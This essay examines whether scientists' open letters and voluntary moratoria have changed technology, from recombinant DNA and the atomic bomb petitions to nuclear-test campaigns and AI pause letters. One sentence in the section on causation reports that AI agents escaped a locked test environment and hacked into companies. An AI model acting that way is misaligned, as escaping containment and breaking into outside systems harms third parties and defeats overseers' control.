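# Have Scientists' Open Letters and Voluntary Moratoria Changed the Course of Technology?

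## What letters and moratoria ask for, and how to tell whether one worked

In July 1974, a group of molecular biologists led by Paul Berg published a letter asking colleagues to stop certain experiments with recombinant DNA, genetic material spliced together from different species. Researchers complied. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, published a letter asking AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. None of the leading companies stopped.

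Scientists have used open letters and voluntary moratoria to try to influence technology since at least 1939, when physicists began withholding papers on nuclear fission. Later attempts concerned nuclear tests, bird flu viruses, edited embryos, military research and AI. Carin Graminius, whose doctoral thesis studies climate researchers' open letters, dates the open letter to the late 18th century, when newspapers were spreading. An attempt worked if it changed a technology's trajectory, meaning how fast it develops, what direction it takes and how people use it.

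### Whom each one binds

People use these terms loosely. In *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation*, the US congressman Josh Gottheimer (2026) endorsed a statement by AI company staff, calling it a petition in the headline and a letter in the text. The terms are worth keeping apart because they differ in whom they bind.

| Instrument | What happens | Whom it binds |
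|---|---|---|
| Open letter | Named signatories publicly ask others to act | Nobody |
| Petition | Signatories ask a particular authority for a decision within its power | Nobody; the authority can ignore it |
| Pledge | Signatories publicly promise to do, or not do, something themselves | The signatories, by their word |
| Voluntary moratorium | People who do a kind of work agree to stop it for a time | Those who agree, with no law behind it |
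| Funding pause | A funder stops specified work that it pays for | Its grantees, and no one else |

The 2023 open letter only asked for a moratorium. Fortune (2023) reported that it called for a "verifiable" halt without explaining how anyone would verify it, and that it asked governments to impose a halt if the companies would not agree. The 1974 letter was also a request. But according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, Berg had already put off some of his own experiments, so he was asking others to join him.

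*Germline genome editing* (Kaan, Xafis and colleagues, 2021) defines a moratorium as a temporary suspension of an activity that is otherwise permitted. A moratorium therefore needs an exit condition, meaning a date, a finding or a safeguard that ends it. By the paper's reasoning, anyone who proposes an open-ended moratorium is proposing a ban. The paper also describes a "bottom-of-the-barrel" scenario in which researchers move to whichever country has the laxest rules. Such a researcher is a defector, someone who goes ahead with work that others are holding back from.

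Funding pauses have more force but apply to fewer people. In October 2014 the US government stopped funding research that it could reasonably expect to make influenza, or the coronaviruses behind SARS and MERS, more dangerous or more transmissible in mammals. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* reports that the pause covered every federal agency, so nobody could move a blocked project from one to another. The paper also describes a waiver for work that an agency head judged "urgently necessary" for public health or national security, and says the pause was to end when a new policy was adopted. The pause did not apply to privately funded laboratories.

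### Four levels of effect

Whether a letter "worked" is really four questions, about compliance, policy, pace and direction, and the answers often disagree.

Compliance means that people stopped the named work. It is harder to measure than it sounds, because the evidence tends to come from interested parties. The standard description of the 1974 moratorium is that scientists "universally observed" it, a phrase found in both the National Library of Medicine's history and Berg (1995). Berg organised the moratorium. He may well be right, but a breach that nobody published would have left little trace. Non-compliance is easier to establish, particularly when the organiser admits it. A year after the 2023 letter, Aguirre (2024) wrote in *The Pause Letter* that the companies "have not paused" and had, if anything, sped up.

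At the policy level, the test is whether a rule or treaty followed, but success can also mean that no law was passed. Berg, in a remark quoted in *Trust in Science*, said the biologists of the 1970s feared that a public debate would bring crippling restrictions on their field. In a case study published by MIRI, an AI safety research institute, Katja Grace found that the 1975 Asilomar conference, where scientists decided how the work could resume, "plausibly averted regulation". For some participants, then, part of the aim was to avoid legislation from Congress, and a count of new statutes would miss that kind of success.

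Pace concerns how long the work was delayed. A field can comply fully and lose almost no time. The National Library of Medicine judges that the 1974 moratorium slowed progress only briefly, and that shared rules helped the work along afterwards. Delay can also outlast its cause. *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, from AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, describes how this happened with nuclear power. Early on, each doubling of total capacity cut the cost per kilowatt by a constant fraction. From around 1970, regulation and public opposition led companies to build fewer plants and try fewer small experimental designs. The industry learned more slowly and costs stayed high, which discouraged further building. Counting only the months when work stopped would badly understate such a delay.

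Direction covers changes in methods or uses. After Asilomar, for instance, the research continued, but in different organisms and rooms. The US guidelines required some experiments to use weakened gut bacteria, of which about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory.

None of these levels measures whether restraint was a good idea. According to MIRI's summary of Grace's study, the specific dangers that prompted the Asilomar conference turned out to be "effectively nonexistent", but the conference appears to have improved general laboratory safety. Experts still disagree about whether the scientists should have known better at the time.

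### How a text can act

A letter can have an effect only through people who read it or hear about it. Graminius disputes the view that open letters draw their power from signatures and not from "facts and truth", arguing that signing is a way of vouching for information and does not make it less accurate.

Signatures can show researchers where their colleagues stand. A researcher who privately worries about a line of work may not know how many others share the worry, and stopping alone means giving up the work while changing little. Game theorists call this an assurance game: each party prefers to hold back if it is confident enough that the others will. A public list of names can supply some of that confidence. The Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, wrote in the preamble to its one-sentence statement on extinction risk in May 2023 that it aimed partly to "create common knowledge" of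 how many experts took the most severe risks seriously (quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'*). Staff at Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind, which normally compete fiercely, signed the July 2026 statement "Pacing the Frontier". Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project told Fortune (2026) that the agreement across companies was "striking".

This only helps if signers hold the views their colleagues infer from their signatures. *Why They're Worried* (2023), a study of why experts signed the pause letter, credits their names with making the letter famous, but finds it unclear whether they agreed with the text as closely as people assumed. If they did not, the letter gave the rest of the field a false impression of where their colleagues stood.

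A letter can also make it politically safer for officials to restrict an industry when the industry's own experts have signed it. Gottheimer, for example, cited more than 1,300 signatories from AI companies when calling for mandatory rules. AI Impacts observes that policymakers tend to defer to whatever they take to be the official scientific view, which may not be what most scientists in the field believe. But Stoutenborough, Bromley-Trujillo and Vedlitz, who study climate scientists' dealings with government, note that very little research has measured scientists' relative influence on policymaking. Officials may also cite a letter to support a rule they already wanted.

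Norms are probably the strongest route where gatekeepers can enforce them. Kaan and colleagues point to the leading medical journals, which require authors to follow common ethics guidance; hundreds of other journals have adopted the same guidance voluntarily. Funders can do more. In the 1970s the US National Institutes of Health funded the vast majority of recombinant DNA projects and could withdraw its support from anyone who ignored the guidelines. But a gatekeeper only has leverage over people who need a grant, a publication or a licence.

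Such norms can also depend on very few people. AI Impacts describes a taboo among climate scientists on research into geoengineering, the deliberate cooling of the planet. The editor of a major climate journal broke it in 2006, and within two years the number of papers on the subject had grown more than twentyfold.

A letter can also draw public attention. Six months after the 2023 letter, Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) concluded that the organisers had failed to get a pause but had helped make it normal to express deep fears about AI. By then, voters were raising such worries with pollsters, and the White House had obtained safety commitments from technology executives. Reid Hoffman, co-founder of Inflection AI, told Axios that the letter was "virtue signaling" and had hurt its authors' credibility with AI developers. If he was right, the letter gained publicity but made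 its authors less credible to the people whose compliance it needed. It is also hard to control what the public concludes. The Chernobyl disaster was a good argument for better-designed reactors, but much of the public took it as an argument for having none.

Some letter writers do not expect any of this. *Open Letters and Climate Communication* (2023) draws on interviews with 20 people who had started or co-written letters on climate change. One said of the group's letter, "we did it mostly to ourselves", because they wanted to leave a conference feeling that they had tried. To study why organisations sign letters, Forster and Heinzel ran an experiment using a real letter campaign about how the International Monetary Fund picks its leader, reported in *Why do civil society organizations campaign to influence intergovernmental organizations?* (2024). They treated visibility and principle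 as possible motives, alongside wanting to have an effect.

### Why cause is hard to show

The effect of a letter is the difference between what happened and the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without it. For a yes-or-no outcome such as a treaty, this is a difference between two probabilities:

effect = P(treaty with the letter) − P(treaty without the letter)

Suppose a treaty had a 60% chance of being signed without the letter and a 70% chance with it. If governments then sign, the letter deserves credit for raising the chance by ten percentage points, but the signing alone doesn't show what either probability was. A letter may also have raised the chance of a treaty that governments never signed.

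An essay in Technology's Stories, a publication on the history of technology, distinguishes "constrained counterfactuals", which are used to identify causes, from "paths not taken", which are used to criticise how things turned out. Judging whether a letter worked requires the first kind. We imagine 1974 or 2023 without the letter but otherwise unchanged, and ask what researchers and officials would have done. It is easier to tell whether a letter made researchers comply than whether it changed policy. No law obliged biologists to stop in 1974, so the letter is the obvious explanation for why they did.

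Timing usually makes it hard to tell whether a letter changed policy, since people write letters about subjects that are already in the news. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the events that preceded the AI staff statement of 28 July 2026. In April Anthropic revealed that an unreleased model could find and exploit long-hidden flaws in widely used software, and the Trump administration took on a gatekeeping role. In June Anthropic called for a globally coordinated way to pause. A week before the statement, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two companies. Those events could have produced both the statement and any rule that followed.

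The 2023 letter has the same problem. Aguirre's review lists the European Union's AI Act among the developments of the following year, but the European Commission had proposed that law in April 2021, almost two years before the letter.

Looking only at the famous cases would also greatly overstate the success rate, because people publish many open letters every year and hardly anyone remembers most of them. Many people do remember Asilomar and regard it as a success, which makes it a powerful precedent. *Trust in Science* notes that some of the scientists who led the call in the 1970s invoked it again in the debate over genome editing.

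Matthijs Maas, a scholar of AI governance, argues that there is a bias in the opposite direction in *Paths Untaken* (2022), an essay for the legal forum Verfassungsblog. People remember dangerous new weapons and failed arms control but mostly overlook technologies that nobody built. When a state does drop a promising technology, later observers often assume that the technology could never have worked. Both biases can be real, and they don't cancel out, because the first makes letters look more effective than they were, while the second hides restraint that often had nothing to do with letters.

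### What the collections of cases can support

Two projects have tried to improve on anecdotal evidence. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for cases where an actor could have expected to gain substantial value from a technology but held back because of the harm to others. The researchers find candidates by brainstorming, asking around and searching related writing, then pick a promising one and answer a standard set of questions about it. By October 2023, AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* listed three investigated cases.

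| Technology | Estimated value forgone | What held it back |
|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century | Scientists and environmental groups opposed the experiments needed first |
| Nuclear power, in some countries | $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year | Political decisions; local opposition that became national; accidents |
| Vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers | $1–10 trillion and 100,000–1 million lives, for COVID-19 | Ethics boards that risk blame for approving a trial but not for refusing one |

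The same page lists about a dozen other candidates, from airships to fracking, that nobody on the project had investigated. The three cases were picked for their promise, so they cannot show how often restraint succeeds. They do suggest that it can succeed even when very large sums are at stake, though AI Impacts itself raises the main doubt, that nobody may have been able to capture that value. Much of the benefit of nuclear power is better public health, which no company can bill for, and it is unclear whether Pfizer would have earned more by having its COVID-19 vaccine two months sooner. The amount anyone could have captured might have been nearer $10 billion than $1 trillion.

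Maas has compiled a broader list, which an online comment by Maas put at about 160 candidate cases, many still needing much more analysis. The Verfassungsblog essay gives a sample, including the majority of the roughly 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states undertook or considered and then abandoned. But some of its examples of delay involve no restraint. Weavers went five thousand years without the flying shuttle, apparently because nobody thought of it. Maas attributes the decline of the early electric car to the more masculine image of petrol engines, but poor batteries would explain it just as well. By Maas's account, only "a few cases" seem to reflect genuine concern about risk, treaty commitments, international standing or public pressure, and scientists' letters could account for only some of those. The list is good evidence that technologies people thought inevitable sometimes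 go unbuilt, but it provides little evidence of what signatures contribute.

A third body of work collects comparisons rather than cases. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, found through keyword searches and reference lists. Hatz left out works that made no recommendation for governing AI or reducing its risks, so the sample includes only writers who thought the comparison useful. Hatz makes a modest case for such analogies, arguing that they supply concepts and warnings even where the technologies differ, and that finding that a nuclear policy would fail for AI is itself a lesson.

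All of these collections include few cases involving the most powerful technologies. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review of whether AI could multiply economic output, points out that there is little record of regulating technologies able to raise output tenfold because few, if any, have existed. It does discuss the precedent of Britain's attempt to keep its industrial machinery and skilled workers at home. Smugglers got both out from the 1780s onwards, and by the 1840s the government had given up and repealed the bans.

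## Physicists and the atomic bomb: withheld papers and an unanswered petition, 1939 to 1946

The physicists who tried to keep fission research secret in 1939 had no laws or customs officers to help them, as Britain had when it tried to keep its machinery at home, and any well-equipped laboratory could have made the same discoveries. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian who had fled Nazi persecution, did most of the organising. In 1945 he also led the petition asking President Harry Truman not to use the atomic bomb on Japan without first publishing surrender terms.

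### The appeal of 1939

A neutron can split a uranium nucleus, which releases energy. If each split also frees enough new neutrons, they split further nuclei and the reaction sustains itself. When news of fission reached New York in January 1939, nobody had shown that it freed any neutrons, and Szilard wanted to keep any such finding from Germany.

Szilard had been worrying about chain reactions since 1933. In *Scientists with a secret* (1976), the historian Spencer Weart describes a scheme that Szilard proposed to the head of physics at Oxford in 1935, under which physicists in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries would share dangerous results only among themselves. British colleagues thought his chain reaction unworkable, which it then was, and found the idea of secrecy alien. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, was no more receptive in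 1939, answering "Nuts!" Fermi thought a chain reaction unlikely and considered it prudent to play down the possibility, while Szilard thought it safer to assume that it would work.

On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, who led a rival team in Paris, that a cable proposing secrecy might follow. Two days later Fermi wrote to Paris about fission without mentioning secrecy. Weeks passed without a cable, and the French team assumed that Szilard had dropped the idea. In mid-March they published their finding that fission releases neutrons.

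The Columbia group had found the same thing and had just sent its own papers to the *Physical Review*. Szilard and Edward Teller, another Hungarian refugee, wanted to hold them back. Fermi disliked the idea but went along with the majority and asked the journal to wait. When the French paper appeared, he thought there was no secret left to keep. Szilard replied that nobody had yet published the most important number, how many neutrons each fission released. He also thought that if Columbia withheld its results, Joliot-Curie would have to agree to do the same, because the Columbia group could read his work while he could not read theirs.

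The full proposal went to Paris by telegram on 31 March. Authors would send papers to journals as usual, to establish who had discovered what first, but the journals would delay printing them. Cooperating laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts. Two leading British physicists promised support, as did a competing group in Washington. Niels Bohr agreed, although he doubted that fission could make a bomb or that anyone could keep it secret.

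Joliot-Curie refused in early April. By Weart's account, he believed in open science, and his team found it hard to believe that everyone else would keep to such an unusual pact. As far as they knew, the proposal came from two refugees loosely attached to Columbia. If someone else published first, they might lose the funding they needed to develop nuclear power, which they expected long before any bomb. They also doubted that manuscripts circulating in four countries could be kept from Germany and the Soviet Union.

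A science news agency made things worse by wrongly reporting that the Washington group had already announced the same neutrons in February. That group had seen only delayed neutrons, which emerge seconds after fission and cannot sustain a chain reaction. Szilard cabled an explanation, but Joliot-Curie still decided to publish.

On 22 April his team's estimate of three to four neutrons per fission appeared in *Nature*. The true figure is about 2.5, but the paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. Scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, and official research followed in both countries. Weart thinks the pact had come "within an inch of success". Only Paris and Columbia were then doing this experiment, which supports his view. Still, German chemists had discovered fission, and German physicists knew why the neutrons mattered. The pact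 might have delayed them, but it seems unlikely to have stopped them for long.

### Censorship by post, 1940

After war broke out in September 1939, scientists in France, Britain and Germany stopped publishing on fission, but American physicists continued. Szilard asked the US government's new uranium committee to arrange secrecy, and suggested paying young physicists extra to compensate for the publications they would give up. The committee did almost nothing. At a meeting in April 1940, an admiral attending as an observer suggested that the scientists censor themselves.

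Szilard had already asked the *Physical Review* to hold his own long paper on how to build a nuclear reactor. He also persuaded Herbert Anderson, a Columbia student, to hold back his doctoral thesis. Then Anderson and Fermi measured how readily carbon absorbs neutrons. The reactor they had in mind needed a moderator, a material that slows neutrons down without absorbing many of them, and their result showed that graphite, a form of carbon, would work. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to keep the figure secret. George Pegram, the senior physicist overseeing the Columbia group, sided with Szilard this time, and Fermi complied.

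In late May Louis Turner of Princeton sent Szilard a paper predicting that a reactor could turn ordinary uranium into a new fissionable element, later called plutonium. Turner agreed to delay publication. But on 15 June the *Physical Review* printed a report from two Berkeley physicists who had observed the first step of that process without recognizing its relevance to bombs. Scientists as far away as Britain protested.

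By then Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin and a new member of the National Academy of Sciences, had found a way to coordinate the withholding of fission papers. As chair of a new subcommittee on uranium publications, he wrote to journal editors proposing that they send him papers on fission before printing them. His committee passed each paper around by post, released the harmless ones and circulated the sensitive ones to a limited number of researchers. Withheld papers would eventually appear in print with their original dates and an acknowledgement of their authors' public spirit. Within weeks, and without government involvement, the committee controlled everything American physicists published on fission.

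Several things had changed since Joliot-Curie's refusal. German troops were overrunning France, and Ernest Lawrence of Berkeley told Breit that he would have opposed such a plan six months earlier. Breit also needed fewer people to agree. The war had already stopped the French and British from publishing, so an American who held back a paper no longer risked losing the credit to physicists in Paris. And Breit went to the editors who handled nearly all important American physics papers, so he did not have to persuade each laboratory separately.

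The editors eventually honored their agreement to publish the withheld papers. APS News (2024) reproduces a letter of 5 March 1946 in which John Tate, editor of the *Physical Review*, forwarded 18 "voluntarily withheld" letters and articles for publication. Two of them reported work on element 94, plutonium. Tate still gave the president of the American Physical Society a chance to stop publication.

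### What the silence cost rivals, and what it told them

The graphite figure may have been the most important result that Breit and Szilard kept out of print. Later in 1940, German scientists made their own measurements and wrongly concluded that carbon absorbs too many neutrons. They turned to heavy water, which contains a rare form of hydrogen, but never got enough of it. Weart suggests that publishing the American figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

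Later historians, including Mark Walker, have doubted that one bad measurement led Germany to reject graphite. Another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, realised that impurities in the graphite could explain the result, but German Army Ordnance judged that purifying graphite on a large scale would cost too much when Norway could supply heavy water. If they are right, the American paper would have corrected the measurement without making purification any cheaper. Germany also never committed anything like the resources of the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme, so a better moderator would probably have given it a working reactor sooner but still no bomb.

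Early in 1942 Georgy Flerov, a physicist serving in the Soviet air force, searched foreign journals for responses to his work on fission. He found none, and noticed that the leading American researchers had stopped publishing on the subject. He inferred that they were working on a bomb, and in April he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet programme. His letter was probably not decisive, because Soviet spies had obtained British reports on the bomb the previous year. But it exposed a weakness in Breit's method, since anyone who knows a field can guess why all its leading researchers have stopped publishing at once.

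Hatz summarises two later assessments. Katja Grace found that Szilard's efforts had "at best limited or ambiguous success", although they probably contributed to later censorship and made physicists more aware of how others might use their work. The philosopher Toby Ord is more sceptical of secrecy in general, because Soviet spies got into the Manhattan Project despite its security. The physicists withheld papers but continued the research, so they gained at most a head start for their own side.

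### The Franck Report

By the spring of 1945 Germany was close to defeat, so the reason many of these scientists had given for building the bomb was disappearing. Szilard, who now worked at the Manhattan Project's Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, tried to reach President Roosevelt, but Roosevelt died before they could meet. Szilard then saw James Byrnes, soon to be Truman's secretary of state. *Physicists and the 1945 Decision to Drop the Bomb* (Byers, 2002) recounts that Szilard came away believing Byrnes wanted the bomb to make the Russians "more manageable".

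In *The Franck Report* (1945), seven of the Chicago scientists, chaired by James Franck, argued against a surprise attack. They estimated that other nations would need three or four years to overcome America's head start and eight to ten to draw level. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949. The scientists argued that only an international agreement could prevent an arms race, and that a country that had secretly built such a weapon and used it without warning would struggle to persuade others to trust it. They proposed demonstrating the bomb to representatives of the United Nations in a desert or on a barren island.

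For readers who thought international control hopeless, the report recommended delay. It argued that the arms race would begin in earnest once the world knew that the bomb worked, so America should keep quiet and build up its lead. The committee acknowledged that this was as good an argument against a demonstration as against bombing Japan early. It also thought that an atomic attack might be acceptable if Japan rejected an ultimatum after a demonstration, and if the United Nations and the American public backed the attack.

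The Chicago scientists finished their report on 11 June 1945, ten days after the Interim Committee, which advised Secretary of War Henry Stimson on the bomb, had agreed that the United States should use it on Japan as soon as possible. Accounts differ on whether the scientists already knew of that decision. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, Arthur Compton, the laboratory's director, told them about it before they set up their own committee. Byers thinks Compton told them only that the Interim Committee existed.

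Compton forwarded the report to Washington. In a covering note, he objected that delay would lengthen the war and lead to more deaths. He also sat on the panel of four physicists, with Fermi, Lawrence and J. Robert Oppenheimer, that advised the Interim Committee. Four days after he forwarded the report, the panel rejected the scientists' case, replying that it saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use".

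### A petition in two drafts

Szilard then tried to reach Truman directly with a petition. In the *Szilard petition, cover letter, July 4, 1945*, he told colleagues that it was important for scientists to go on record with their moral opposition, however small their chance of influencing events.

Szilard wrote two versions of the petition. *Leo Szilard’s Petition to the President* (1945) is dated 3 July, and *A Petition to the President of the United States* (1945) is dated 17 July.

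| | 3 July | 17 July |
|---|---|---|
| Final request | No atomic bombs "in the present phase of the war" | No atomic bombs unless Japan has refused surrender terms published in detail |
| Purpose of the weapon | "ruthless annihilation of cities" | Phrase removed |
| US air raids on Japan | Compared with German raids on English cities | Comparison removed |
| America's lead | Not discussed | Brings an "obligation of restraint" |
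| Signatures in Chicago | 59 | 70 |

Szilard rewrote the petition to win more support, but on these figures the changes gained him only eleven more names. Compton later said that the first version had rejected the bomb outright and that colleagues had forced Szilard to accept its use. Kirstein (2001), in *Manhattan Project Scientists and the Use of the Atomic Bomb*, calls this a myth, arguing that both drafts were conditional and differed mainly in tone. He is right about the body of the first version, dated 3 July, which says that America might have to re-examine its position if Japan refused public terms. But only the 17 July version includes such a condition in its closing request.

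Counts of the petition's signatures differ because the signers used nine separate copies. Szilard reported 67 at the time, while the National Archives lists have 70 names, including his own. The signers ranged from junior chemists to Eugene Wigner, who later won a Nobel Prize. Of the seven people who wrote the Franck Report, only Szilard and J. J. Nickson signed the petition.

Wigner took the petition to the project's laboratory in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, where 18 people signed a version calling for an explicit warning to Japan. *The July 1945 Szilard Petition on the Atomic Bomb*, by the microbiologist Howard Gest, reports that at least 67 others, including Gest, signed a text asking for a demonstration first. Military officials then stopped the petition from circulating, saying it revealed how close the bomb was to completion. At Los Alamos, where scientists were assembling the weapon, Oppenheimer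 persuaded Teller not to circulate it.

Some of Szilard's colleagues wanted the bomb used. Two Oak Ridge scientists, George Parker and D. S. Ballantine, wrote what they called a "counterpetition". They accused Szilard of endangering the project's security and claimed to speak for people with children at the front. They predicted that atomic bombs would become an "everyday implement of war". Parker also wrote to Compton that a victory won with the bomb would help America to tame Russia. Kirstein describes their group as small but vocal, so the counterpetition is weak evidence of how many colleagues agreed with them.

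Szilard gave the petition to Compton on 19 July, with the signed copy in a sealed envelope for the president. Compton passed it to Colonel Kenneth Nichols, who sent it on 25 July to General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, and recommended forwarding it to Truman "with the proper comments". Groves kept it for about a week. It reached Stimson's office on 1 August, five days before an American aircraft bombed Hiroshima. Truman was still at the Potsdam Conference in Germany. The Interim Committee's secretary later wrote, in a memorandum that Gest reproduces, that the proper authorities had already settled the question and that sending the papers on would serve "no useful purpose". Officials filed the petition as secret.

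Groves's delay probably didn't change the outcome. Planning was far advanced, and Truman could have argued that he had already met Szilard's main condition, because the Allies publicly demanded Japan's surrender on 26 July and Japan did not accept. Szilard could reasonably have disagreed, since he had asked for detailed terms and the Allied declaration left the emperor's future unclear. But he had softened the petition so much that it no longer clearly ruled out Truman's decision to use the bomb.

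Army officials later drew up lists marking each signer as "Important" or "Not Important". Gene Dannen, who transcribed the petition, suspects that the officials meant to retaliate. Kirstein found no evidence of a purge. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016) reports that few signers continued in weapons work, some because they could not get security clearance and others because they still objected to the work.

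### One poll, three majorities

In the same month Compton asked the chemist Farrington Daniels to find out what the Chicago scientists thought. According to Foreign Policy In Focus' *If They'd Listened to the Scientists*, they chose which of five procedures came closest to their view of how to use "any new weapons that may develop" in the war with Japan. Daniels (1945), in *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists*, counted 150 votes.

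| Option | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Use the weapon in whatever way is militarily most effective | 23 | 15% |
| 2. Give a "military demonstration" in Japan, then another chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
| 3. Give an experimental demonstration in the US with Japanese representatives present, then another chance to surrender before full use | 39 | 26% |
| 4. Demonstrate it publicly but withhold military use | 16 | 11% |
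| 5. Keep it secret and do not use it in this war | 3 | 2% |

Daniels estimated that about two-thirds of the eligible scientists voted. Ptak (2008), a bookseller who drew attention to the poll, puts the number asked at around 250, which would make the turnout 60%. The date of the vote is also uncertain. Daniels gave it as "Thursday", 18 July, but 18 July was a Wednesday, and Ptak places the vote before the first bomb test on 16 July.

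Nichols cited the first two options to Groves as evidence that the better-informed scientists supported the military's plans. He later combined those two options and wrote that 61% favoured using the bomb against Japan in a military setting. In 1960, *U.S. News & World Report* combined options 2 and 3 and found 72% in favour of a demonstration first. Including option 4 raises that figure to 83%.

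All three sums are correct. Both sides needed the 69 people who chose option 2, but the ballot didn't define "military demonstration". As Kirstein explains, the phrase could mean a limited strike on a military target with few civilian deaths, but people often used it as a euphemism for bombing a city. A voter who imagined an attack on an isolated naval base and one who imagined Hiroshima could have ticked the same box. The poll is clearer at the extremes, where only 13% wanted to withhold the bomb from military use entirely and 15% wanted to leave the matter to military judgement.

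### The campaign for civilian control

After Japan surrendered, the Manhattan District, the Army office that ran the bomb project, told Szilard that its limits on releasing information still applied. When he tried to publish the petition, Groves had it reclassified as secret, and it stayed secret until 1958. But the public knew about the bomb by the end of the war, and Congress had to decide who would control it.

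In October 1945 the War Department's preferred plan, the May–Johnson bill, came before Congress. It would have created a part-time commission on which serving military officers could sit, and imposed heavy penalties on scientists who broke its secrecy rules. Its sponsors hoped to pass it after a single day of hearings. Scientists from the wartime laboratories protested, won another hearing and set up in Washington to lobby against the bill. The organisation they founded became the Federation of American Scientists. According to Physics Today's *A tale of openness and secrecy*, the federation's founders argued from early on that there was "no secret to be kept".

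Senator Brien McMahon, chair of a new Senate committee on atomic energy, took up their cause and introduced a rival bill for a full-time civilian commission. Szilard testified before the committee. According to a press report headlined *Army, Navy Shape Bomb Test at Sea*, he estimated that America would need ten years and $20 billion a year to disperse its cities and industries against atomic attack, while the Soviet Union would need two or three years. Franck's committee had made much the same argument in secret, and now senators and newspaper readers could hear it. Truman backed civilian control and signed the Atomic Energy Act on 1 August 1946.

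The scientists did better this time partly because they no longer depended on their opponents to pass on their message. Groves had been able to keep their petition in his office until it was nearly too late, but he couldn't hold up a congressional hearing in the same way. Delay now also helped the scientists, because each week without a vote gave them more time to lobby. Legislators also needed them, because hardly anyone else could explain what the bomb was.

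The scientists who backed the McMahon bill were also asking for less than the petitioners of July 1945, who wanted the president to hold back a weapon in the middle of a war. The bill changed who ran the nuclear programme but left the weapons in production. White House officials who had their own objections to military control also supported it, so the scientists cannot take all the credit. Nor were the scientists united, since Oppenheimer, Fermi and Lawrence had at first endorsed the May–Johnson bill.

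The new law kept strict secrecy, including severe penalties for disclosing atomic information, and gave the military a formal liaison committee. The scientists' larger hope, international control, failed. Hatz describes the years from 1944 to 1951 as a period when governments seriously considered proposals that would normally have seemed naive, among them the American Baruch Plan to place dangerous nuclear work under an international body. The Soviet Union rejected the plan, by one account because it saw an attempt to lock in American dominance. Meanwhile the United States kept developing its arsenal. Truman signed the act a week after the second of that summer's two test explosions at Bikini Atoll.

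## The scientists' campaign against nuclear tests, 1955 to 1963

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll that was about a thousand times as powerful as the bomb dropped on Hiroshima. The test, code-named Bravo, dropped radioactive dust, or fallout, on nearby islanders and on the crew of a Japanese tuna boat, one of whom died. Only about half the radioactivity from such tests fell nearby, according to the physicist Frank von Hippel (2025) in *The Role of Scientists in Reducing Nuclear Threats*. The rest rose into the stratosphere and drifted down around the world for years. It included strontium-90, which takes about 30 years to lose half its radioactivity. Because strontium behaves like calcium, it passes from grass into milk and from milk into children's bones. The fallout also included carbon-14, which lasts for thousands of years and could harm people not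 yet born. No one on Earth could avoid the added risk, which was tiny for any one person, though scientists disagreed about how tiny.

### Russell, Einstein and Pugwash

The British philosopher Bertrand Russell warned about hydrogen bombs in a BBC broadcast in December 1954. According to The Caravan, an Indian magazine, he then consulted Albert Einstein and circulated a text based on the broadcast among scientists on both sides of the Cold War. Einstein signed it days before he died in April 1955, and Russell released it in London on 9 July.

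Physics Today's *Russell–Einstein manifesto* (2015) lists the other nine signatories: Cecil Powell and Joseph Rotblat from Britain, Linus Pauling, Hermann Muller and Percy Bridgman from the United States, Max Born from West Germany, Frédéric Joliot-Curie from France, Leopold Infeld from Poland and Hideki Yukawa from Japan. Joliot-Curie, who had refused Szilard's secrecy pact in 1939, was by then a prominent Communist. His name helped Russell show that the statement did not side with the West, but it also gave critics something to attack.

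The signatories warned of "universal death" and urged governments to settle their disputes peacefully. They didn't ask for an end to testing. Their most practical request was for scientists to hold a conference on the danger, which needed no government's agreement but still took two years to happen. India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, offered to host it in Delhi, but the organisers cancelled after the Suez crisis and the Hungarian uprising of 1956. The industrialist Cyrus Eaton then paid for a meeting in his home town of Pugwash, Nova Scotia, in July 1957.

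The meetings continued, mostly out of public view, and gave American and Soviet scientists a way to discuss arms control informally. Physics Today's *The first nuclear test ban treaty* credits Pugwash and similar groups with using back channels to work out a treaty that both superpowers could accept. The evidence for that is thin. In *Article Review Forum No. 852* (Evangelista, Clavarino and colleagues, 2019), Lodovica Clavarino suggests that historians should next study what Pugwash changed in states' military policies. The case for Pugwash's influence on the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences is stronger. Von Hippel reports that American scientists in a group that met after Pugwash conferences persuaded Soviet colleagues that such defences would be counterproductive, and that the Soviet scientists then persuaded their leaders.

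### The Göttingen declaration

In West Germany the dispute was about who should have nuclear weapons. The government wanted tactical, or battlefield, weapons for its new army. A group of nuclear physicists first tried to dissuade the defence minister, Franz Josef Strauss, in private. According to the University of Göttingen, they gave up on that approach when Chancellor Konrad Adenauer called tactical weapons "especially harmless" on 5 April 1957. A week later 18 of them published a declaration, written mainly by Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker.

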